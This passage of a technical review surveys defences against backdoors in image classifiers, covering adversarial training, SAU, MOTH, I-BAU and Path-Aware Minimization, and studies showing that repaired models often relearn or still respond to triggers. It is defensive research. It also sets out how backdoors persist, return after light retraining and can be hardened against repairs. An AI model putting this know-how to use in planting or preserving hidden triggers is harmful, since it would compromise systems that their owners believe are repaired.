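The attack success rate stayed low throughout, but clean accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points lower with the ImageNet photographs than with the held-back images. Pruning lost the least accuracy, probably because it changes fewer weights. The losses can be much larger on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, a variant of fine-tuning called FT-SAM left clean accuracy between 15% and 22% when the clean set came from a generative model.

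Wei, Yang and colleagues reduce this loss by adjusting the clean images before the repair. They change each colour value by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the backdoored model more confident in the image's true label. This raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1% with the ImageNet photographs, and raised FT-SAM's accuracy to 40–45% on Tiny ImageNet. ASR rose in some cases and fell in others, mostly by less than one percentage point.

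The adjustment could add the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, since doing so would effectively raise the backdoored model's confidence. The limit of 0.1 is meant to prevent this, and Wei, Yang and colleagues report that the adjusted images didn't resemble poisoned ones.

### Overfitting to the training perturbations

The most extreme known case of overfitting comes from models without a planted backdoor. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against a one-step attack with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Between a version saved earlier in training and the final network, accuracy on test images rose from 34.3% to 76.6% under that attack but fell from 26.0% to 0% under a ten-step attack. The network therefore appeared to become more robust when tested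 only against the one-step attack.

Zhao and colleagues compare this failure to a backdoor. The one-step attack uses the true label to compute its change to the image, so the change can carry information about the label. They found that the changes for each class shared a pattern, which the network could use to identify the class, much as a backdoored network uses a trigger. When they penalised this pattern during training, the collapse did not happen, and the final network scored 44.2% under the one-step attack and 34.0% under the ten-step attack. A defender who chooses one-step training to save time could cause the same collapse in a backdoored model.

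Training against one kind of pattern may also give little protection against another. Tao and colleagues trained an ImageNet model against universal perturbations. The smallest patch that made the model classify dogs as "cat" hardly grew, from a size of 1,058 to 1,118, compared with 1,598 in an adversarially trained model. They point out that a universal perturbation may cause dogs to be misclassified into several classes, so resisting it does not necessarily make it harder to get them all classified as "cat".

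Tao and colleagues find that training directly on generated triggers also makes the decision boundary oscillate. These triggers are much larger than ordinary adversarial changes, so training against one moves the boundary far towards the other class, and training in the opposite direction pushes it back. The model learns to resist each new pattern, but the two classes end up little farther apart. MOTH therefore trains on both directions together.

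Wei and colleagues observed similar instability in the ASR itself when they adversarially trained a Tiny ImageNet model with an overlay backdoor. Over 100 passes through the clean set, the ASR fluctuated instead of falling steadily. They attribute this to the many adversarial examples unrelated to the trigger. A real defender can't measure the ASR, so whether training stops when it is low depends partly on luck.

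In the shorter comparison with SAU, this kind of training left an average attack success rate of 18.1%, but the rate ranged from 2.5% for a patch trigger to 38.0% for an overlay.

### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting can occur even with a full training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, identified it in models without backdoors. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first scheduled learning-rate cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although error on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, error on attacked test images rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

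Rice and colleagues addressed overfitting with early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that does best on held-out images under attack. This made ordinary adversarial training about as good as TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4%. They also tried several other remedies, but none clearly beat early stopping when training ran to the end.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation based on features that several classes share. Wheels help a network tell cars from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can lower it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars, such as the shape of the roof. The network then fails on new images where an attack has disturbed those few features.

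Their measurements fit this account. They calculated how similar the features behind each class score were to those behind the other scores, and this similarity fell sharply as robust overfitting set in. This evidence is mainly correlational, though they also derive the effect in a simplified mathematical model.

Robust overfitting is slight at a budget of 2/255, worsens up to about 8/255, and then weakens. At 8/255, accuracy under attack fell 5.3 percentage points from its peak, compared with 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. Wei, Guo and Wang suggest that networks trained with very large budgets learn few shared features, so they have fewer to lose. Peak accuracy under attack was 47.8% at 8/255 and 31.3% at 16/255, so the smaller drop isn't a reason to prefer a large budget.

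Nobody appears to have tracked robust overfitting while a backdoored model trains. The closest test is Manoj and Blum's experiment on handwritten digits, which gives only final results. With 5% of the data poisoned, an allowed change could make the network misclassify 13% of training images and 9% of test images. At the highest poisoning rate, these figures were 41% and 19%.

Overfitting normally makes the test figure higher than the training figure. Here it was lower, probably because a network that ignores the trigger gets the mislabelled training images wrong. Comparing training and test results alone can therefore miss overfitting when the training data is poisoned.

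*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) found a related problem with poisons that have no trigger and are meant to damage robustness. On CIFAR-10, stronger poisoning narrowed the gap between training and test robustness but also lowered test robustness, so a small gap does not show that a model is safe.

Robust overfitting might strengthen a backdoor late in training. A network that has stopped improving on ordinary images can still reduce its loss by memorising the mislabelled ones, and learning the trigger is an easy way to do that. A simple test would be to record the attack success rate (ASR) after each epoch.

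### Why larger budgets cost more accuracy

A model can be robust within ε of both a cat image and a dog image only if the two are at least 2ε apart, just as with an image and its copy with the trigger. This limit can't explain much of the loss of clean accuracy at ordinary values of ε. At 8/255, it applies only to images that differ by less than 16 levels out of 255 in every colour value, which look almost identical. The model confuses the classes at a smaller ε than this limit implies because the features that distinguish them become unreliable.

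Suppose, as in the simplified model of Wei, Guo and Wang, that one feature has an average strength of μ in cats and zero in dogs, and another has the reverse. On a picture of a cat, an attacker can lower the cat feature by ε and raise the dog feature by ε, so the gap between them shrinks from μ to μ − 2ε and disappears at ε = μ/2. Ships and frogs differ in many strong features, so a classifier can still separate them without some of those features, but cats and dogs may differ only in weak ones.

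Training drops features shared between classes at an even smaller budget. Wei, Guo and Wang prove that, in their model, training gives these features no weight once the budget exceeds some threshold below μ/2, although using them would still improve accuracy under attack.

Methods that push classes apart with a single pattern face a similar limit. In the adversarially trained ImageNet model, the smallest patch that made the model classify dogs as cats had begun to look like a cat's face. If the patch grows into a clear picture of a cat, training the model to label the patched image "dog" teaches it to ignore real cats. Tao and colleagues found that the distance between cats and dogs soon stops growing, even with more training.

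The next table compares the cost in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The models and training schedules differ, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Largest change in training | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | L∞, 8/255 | 90.0% | 79.3% | Weng and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | L∞, 16/255 | About 94% | About 70% | Gao and colleagues |
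| SAU | L∞, 0.1 (about 26/255) | 91.0% | 89.5% | Wei and colleagues |
| SAU | L∞, 0.2 (51/255) | 91.0% | 90.4% | Wei and colleagues |
| MOTH | No fixed limit | 91.5% | 90.3% | Tao and colleagues |

SAU allows image changes several times larger than adversarial training does, but reduces accuracy far less. Because it doesn't require the model to give changed images their true label, it doesn't force the regions around cats and dogs to overlap. SAU's small accuracy loss also means that it doesn't produce a radius of 0.2. Wei and colleagues report that many changes within this limit still fooled the repaired model.

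Accuracy on clean images and under attack depends on the training method, even when the perturbation budget is the same. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues stabilised two versions of one-step training. One reached 74.8% accuracy on clean images and 36.2% under a ten-step attack, while the other reached 65.3% and 40.1%.

### Checks that don't require the trigger

A defender can set aside some clean images and compare the model's accuracy and estimated radii on them with those on the images used for repair. A large gap suggests overfitting to the repair images. But the held-out images don't contain the trigger, so the check can miss a surviving backdoor. If every clean image came from the web, it can also miss a loss of accuracy on the images the model was built for. The check is imprecise for small sets too. If a defender with 50 images sets aside ten, each one changes the measured accuracy by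 ten percentage points.

Testing with a different and stronger attack than the one used in training would have exposed the collapse that Zhao and colleagues describe. Such a test can still miss a trigger outside the attack's limits, such as a bright patch when the attack can change each colour value only slightly.

The defender can also search again, with new starting points and a different search method, for small patterns that make the model classify images of one class as another. A very small pattern may mean that the repair failed, or it may be a natural backdoor like those Tao and colleagues found in ordinary models. A search for patches may miss a warp or a colour filter.

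Repeating these tests on training checkpoints can show whether the decision boundary oscillates. Early stopping can limit robust overfitting, but the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out images may not have the lowest attack success rate.

During training from scratch, an unusually high robust loss can be a sign of poisoned data, but small attacks are hard to notice. On CIFAR-10, 75 mislabelled images are enough to create a backdoor, and they would raise the training error by at most 0.15 percentage points, or less if the network learns the trigger.

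## Is the backdoor removed or only suppressed?

A low attack success rate (ASR) after a repair means that the original trigger no longer works on the model in its current state. The network may still contain much of what it learned about the trigger, in which case a little more training or a different pattern could make it predict the target class again. In most published tests, repaired models keep traces of the backdoor, though some of these tests lack an important control.

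A backdoor is fully removed if the repaired model behaves like one that never saw the poisoned images. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) points out that research on machine unlearning already uses this standard. Unlearning methods try to make a model forget part of its training data, and researchers compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without that data.

### Retraining a repaired model

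In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether defences had removed a backdoor by retraining the repaired models on a few poisoned images, including in experiments on CIFAR-10.

1. Take a repaired model with a low ASR.
2. Assemble 1,000 training images, nearly all of them clean. Include five poisoned images for a patch, one for a noise overlay, ten for a faint pattern that varies between images, or two for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack.
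3. Train the model on these images for five epochs.
4. Measure ASR again on test images.

Retraining quickly raised the attack success rate (ASR) again after each of the five repair methods. On average, ASR recovered by about 82% for ANP, which prunes suspicious units, and by about 85% for FST, which resets the last layer and fine-tunes the network. For example, with an 18-layer ResNet and 5% poisoning, FST reduced average ASR to 0.7%, but retraining raised it to 93.9%.

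Two kinds of model kept a low ASR. Never-poisoned models of the same type averaged 2.7% after the same retraining. Models repaired with correct labels and the real trigger, which a defender normally doesn't know, averaged 2.2%.

Min and colleagues used few poisoned images because ten images with the patch would also have substantially raised the ASR of a never-poisoned model. The test therefore detects whether one model learns a trigger more easily than another, but it doesn't measure how much more easily, because they tested each trigger with only one number of images.

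The repair itself might also make a network easier to retrain. To rule this out, researchers would need to repair a never-poisoned model in the same way and then retrain it. Xu and colleagues used a similar control to study clean accuracy. They trained twins of backdoored CIFAR-10 models on data with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor, and applied the same defences to both. I-BAU lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 percentage points in the twins, more than in the backdoored models. A repair can therefore change a network considerably even when there is no working backdoor to remove.

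### The result for I-BAU

The robustness-based method in this test is I-BAU, which trains a model to resist a single pattern added to all images. The table shows its ASR on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, and the ASR of never-poisoned models after the same retraining.

| Trigger | ResNet-18: after I-BAU | ResNet-18: after retraining | ResNet-18: never poisoned, retrained | ResNet-50: after I-BAU | ResNet-50: after retraining | ResNet-50: never poisoned, retrained |
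|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.6% | 100% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 17.9% | 4.1% |
| Noise overlay | 5.8% | 100% | 8.1% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 3.6% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 1.6% | 94.0% | 1.3% | 6.6% | 92.9% | 3.0% |
| Clean-label attack | 2.5% | 99.3% | 1.3% | 3.9% | 23.7% | 4.4% |

On the smaller network, the backdoor came back almost completely for every trigger. On ResNet-50, it came back for two triggers and only weakly for the other two. Min and colleagues don't explain these exceptions. The larger network can't fully explain them, because the patch backdoor's ASR returned to between 67% and 100% on ResNet-50 after the other four repairs. On a third network, DenseNet-161, average ASR after I-BAU rose from 6.8% to 85.8%.

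Training against a shared pattern therefore doesn't reliably prevent a backdoor from returning. The test did not include SAU or MOTH, so it's unclear whether they would do better.

### Traces in the network's activations

Zhu and colleagues looked for remains of the backdoor without retraining. They picked out the internal units that respond most to the trigger and measured how similar these units' activations on trigger inputs were in different models. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over the network's layers of

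(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

where S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models, and S_clean is the similarity between a never-poisoned model and the backdoored one. A value of 0 means that the repaired model resembles the never-poisoned model, and 1 means that it still matches the backdoored model. If S_repaired is 0.7 and S_clean is 0.4 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.5.

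Many repaired models had a high coefficient despite an ASR near zero. The coefficient was relatively low for I-BAU and SAU and notably high for FST. Zhu and colleagues suggest that I-BAU and SAU change the units more because their training resembles adversarial training, whereas FST mainly disrupts the activations by resetting a layer.

This evidence mildly favours robustness-based repair. But in the retraining test on ResNet-18, backdoors returned about as fully after I-BAU as after FST, despite I-BAU's lower coefficient. A small remnant of the original response may be enough for a network to relearn the trigger quickly.

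### The path back to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues attribute the backdoor's quick return to the repaired model's position in weight space. Each model is a point in this space, with its millions of weights as coordinates. Distance in weight space is measured between two models, whereas the robustness radius is a distance between two images with the model held fixed.

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if every network on the straight line between them performs about as well as the two at the ends. With W₀ for the backdoored weights and W₁ for the repaired ones, the networks on that line are

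W_t = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁.

At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its backdoored and repaired values. Min and colleagues measured performance at points along the line between the two models and found almost no rise in error on clean images at any of them. The behaviour on trigger inputs did change along the line, and they conclude that the backdoored and repaired models lie in separate low-loss regions.

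The important difference between repairs was how much weight the backdoored model could have in the mixture before ASR began to return. With the usual methods, ASR had recovered by more than 20% when the backdoored model's share was somewhat more than half. For models repaired with the real trigger, ASR stayed at or below 2% until that share exceeded 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the usual repairs leave models too close to the backdoored model along this path, so a little retraining can push them back.

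"Close" is relative here, because t is a fraction of each model's own path. Two repaired models at t = 0.5 may be at very different distances from the backdoored weights.

Weight distance alone also doesn't show that a backdoor has gone. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, use the fact that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If we reorder them and rearrange the connections to the next layer to match, nearly every weight in those layers may change, but the network gives the same output for every image. Two models can therefore be far apart in weight space and have the same backdoor. Wei, Liu and Zha note that enlarging the last layer's weights also adds distance without necessarily changing any decision, so their repair method, D3, keeps the size of those weights fixed.

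Moving the weights away from their backdoored values can still help if this changes the network's behaviour. Wei, Liu and Zha fine-tuned four backdoored models on clean images, but all except the one with the patch backdoor still responded strongly to the trigger. The researchers then moved the weights further along the straight line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned ones. The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply, with little harm to performance on clean images.

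An attacker can try to make this escape harder by training the backdoored model so that the backdoor survives larger changes to the weights. Abad, Krček and colleagues found that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, but Wei, Liu and Zha ran such tests. Against their strongest version of a patch attack, ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 71.2%, while D3 left 1.2%. Their main experiments don't include retraining on poisoned images, so the backdoor might still return quickly after D3.

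*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used a few clean images to train a curved path between two backdoored models, and found that models along the path resisted the trigger. In later tests on CIFAR-10 by Peng and colleagues, this repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a patch trigger to 7.6% but left that of an overlay trigger at 99.0%. Their own method, which connects the backdoored model to a reordered copy of itself, reduced both rates to below 11%.

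### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to move the repaired model farther along the path. PAM first uses BTI, a trigger-reconstruction method, to turn clean images into substitutes for trigger inputs. It then trains the model on these substitutes and on clean images, all with their true labels. Each update has three steps.

1. Starting from the current weights W, take a step of length ρ back towards the backdoored weights W₀.
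2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Use this gradient to update W.

The training objective is

min over W of E [ L( W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖, x, y ) ].

A model slightly closer to W₀ responds more strongly to the trigger, so its loss on the substitute trigger inputs is higher. The gradient at that model keeps pushing the weights away from W₀ even after the loss at W has become small. The following averages are for an 18-layer ResNet with 5% poisoning.

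| Dataset | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.6% | 7.5% | 73.1% | 68.2% |

PAM came close to repair with the real trigger, although the pattern that varies by image still reached 14.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

BTI trains on the same kind of reconstructed images as PAM but lacks PAM's backward step towards the backdoored weights, and the ASR of its CIFAR-10 backdoors returned to between 69% and 100%. Adding FT-SAM, which looks for weights that perform well under small changes in the direction that raises the loss most, didn't help. The backward step seems to matter, and so does its length. With the noise overlay, ASR after retraining was 33.3% at ρ = 0.1, 10.1% at 0.3 and 2.7% at 0.5.

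These results support the weight-space explanation, but having to choose ρ is a weakness of PAM. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two triggers and 0.9 for the other two, and a defender wouldn't know which trigger was present. They recommend choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%. PAM also depends on how well BTI imitates the trigger.

### Alternative triggers

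A repaired model might ignore the original trigger but still respond to other patterns that have the same effect inside the network. Abad, Franch and colleagues call these alternative triggers. They claim to prove that backdoor training inevitably creates them, but their argument depends on several assumptions and is weaker than a general theorem.

Let φ(x) be the features that the last layer receives for image x. The backdoor direction d is the average difference between the features of trigger inputs and those of the same images without the trigger, scaled to length 1.

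1. The trigger shifts the features of most images roughly along d.
2. The last layer gives the target class a much higher score when the features move along d.
3. Any other change to an image that shifts its features in the same way therefore also favours the target class.
4. The network compresses thousands of pixel values into 512 features, so many different changes to an image should produce similar shifts.

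Measurements support the first two steps. In a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, moving the features of clean images along d by 60% of the trigger's usual shift raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%. The fourth step is plausible, but having fewer features than pixels doesn't guarantee that a small change to the image can produce the shift.

Abad, Franch and colleagues then searched for such changes separately for each image. They tested two repairs, BAN and NAD, on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of trigger. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its internal units, and NAD trains it to imitate the attention patterns of a clean network.

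| Repair | ASR of original trigger | ASR of alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8.6% to 21.1% | 74.2% to 87.5% |
| NAD | 7.9% to 10.4% | 63.4% to 85.0% |

The original trigger's ASR had mostly fallen to about chance level. Alternative triggers also often worked after fine-tuning with the known trigger and correct labels, a repair much like the one that did so well in the retraining test. Apparently, a model can be slow to relearn one trigger even when other triggers still easily move inputs into the target class.

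It is less certain that this route is the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues and Min and colleagues both found that small changes to trigger inputs can bring the target class back in repaired models. But the changes Zhu and colleagues made also succeeded 85% of the time on never-poisoned CIFAR-10 models, compared with 94% on repaired ones. Abad, Franch and colleagues checked that the original triggers did nothing in never-poisoned models, but they don't report searching for alternative triggers on such models, so some of the alternative triggers they found may be ordinary adversarial examples. Searching along d makes the backdoor a more likely cause, although a standard targeted attack that ignored d often had similar success.

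Abad, Franch and colleagues also found that untargeted attacks rarely pushed images into the target class, and concluded that the backdoor region isn't near most clean images. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* reports the opposite tendency. If Abad, Franch and colleagues are right about their models, training that only moves the nearest decision boundary away from clean images could leave the backdoor region largely unchanged. They did not test I-BAU, SAU or adversarial training.

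### Are the two kinds of distance related?

Nobody appears to have measured weight distance and robustness radii together in repaired models, and neither determines the other. Reordering a network's units moves it far in weight space but leaves every radius the same. Slightly increasing the last layer's bias for "bird" hardly moves the model but brings the "bird" boundary closer to every image outside that class.

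The second example suggests that a trigger input may lie only just outside the target class after a repair, because a clean radius slightly larger than the trigger length guarantees only a small margin. A small change to the weights could then return the input to that class. Researchers could test this by measuring the distance from each trigger input to the target class after repair, then checking whether the closest inputs return first during retraining.

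Min and colleagues come closest to linking distance in weight space to robustness radius. Their altered inputs imitate the effect of retraining while the weights stay fixed, which shows that a bounded change to an image can sometimes have the same effect as a change to the weights. Their result doesn't show that models closer together in weight space have smaller radii.

### Does an attacker have this kind of access?

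One objection to the retraining test is that an attacker usually can't retrain someone else's model. Min and colleagues themselves say that changing the weights isn't practical in a real attack. An attacker who could retrain the model could also install a new backdoor. Ten patch images are already enough to make a never-poisoned model respond noticeably, so needing only five is a small advantage.

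The objection limits the practical threat, but the test is still evidence of what remains in the network. The objection is also weaker when the owner keeps training the model. If new images come from the same source as the original poisoned ones, a few may carry the trigger, and the attacker then needs no access to the weights.

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor that stays inactive, even when the trigger is present, until the owner fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, with no further action from the attacker. But the attacker designed this backdoor to return, and one left over from an ordinary repair may behave differently. The retraining test always included poisoned images, so it can't show whether clean images alone would bring a backdoor back.

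If a model's weights never change, alternative triggers are the more relevant concern because they require changes only to the input. However, the searches by Abad, Franch and colleagues used the model's internal features and gradients, which an attacker may not have if the owner provides only the model's outputs.
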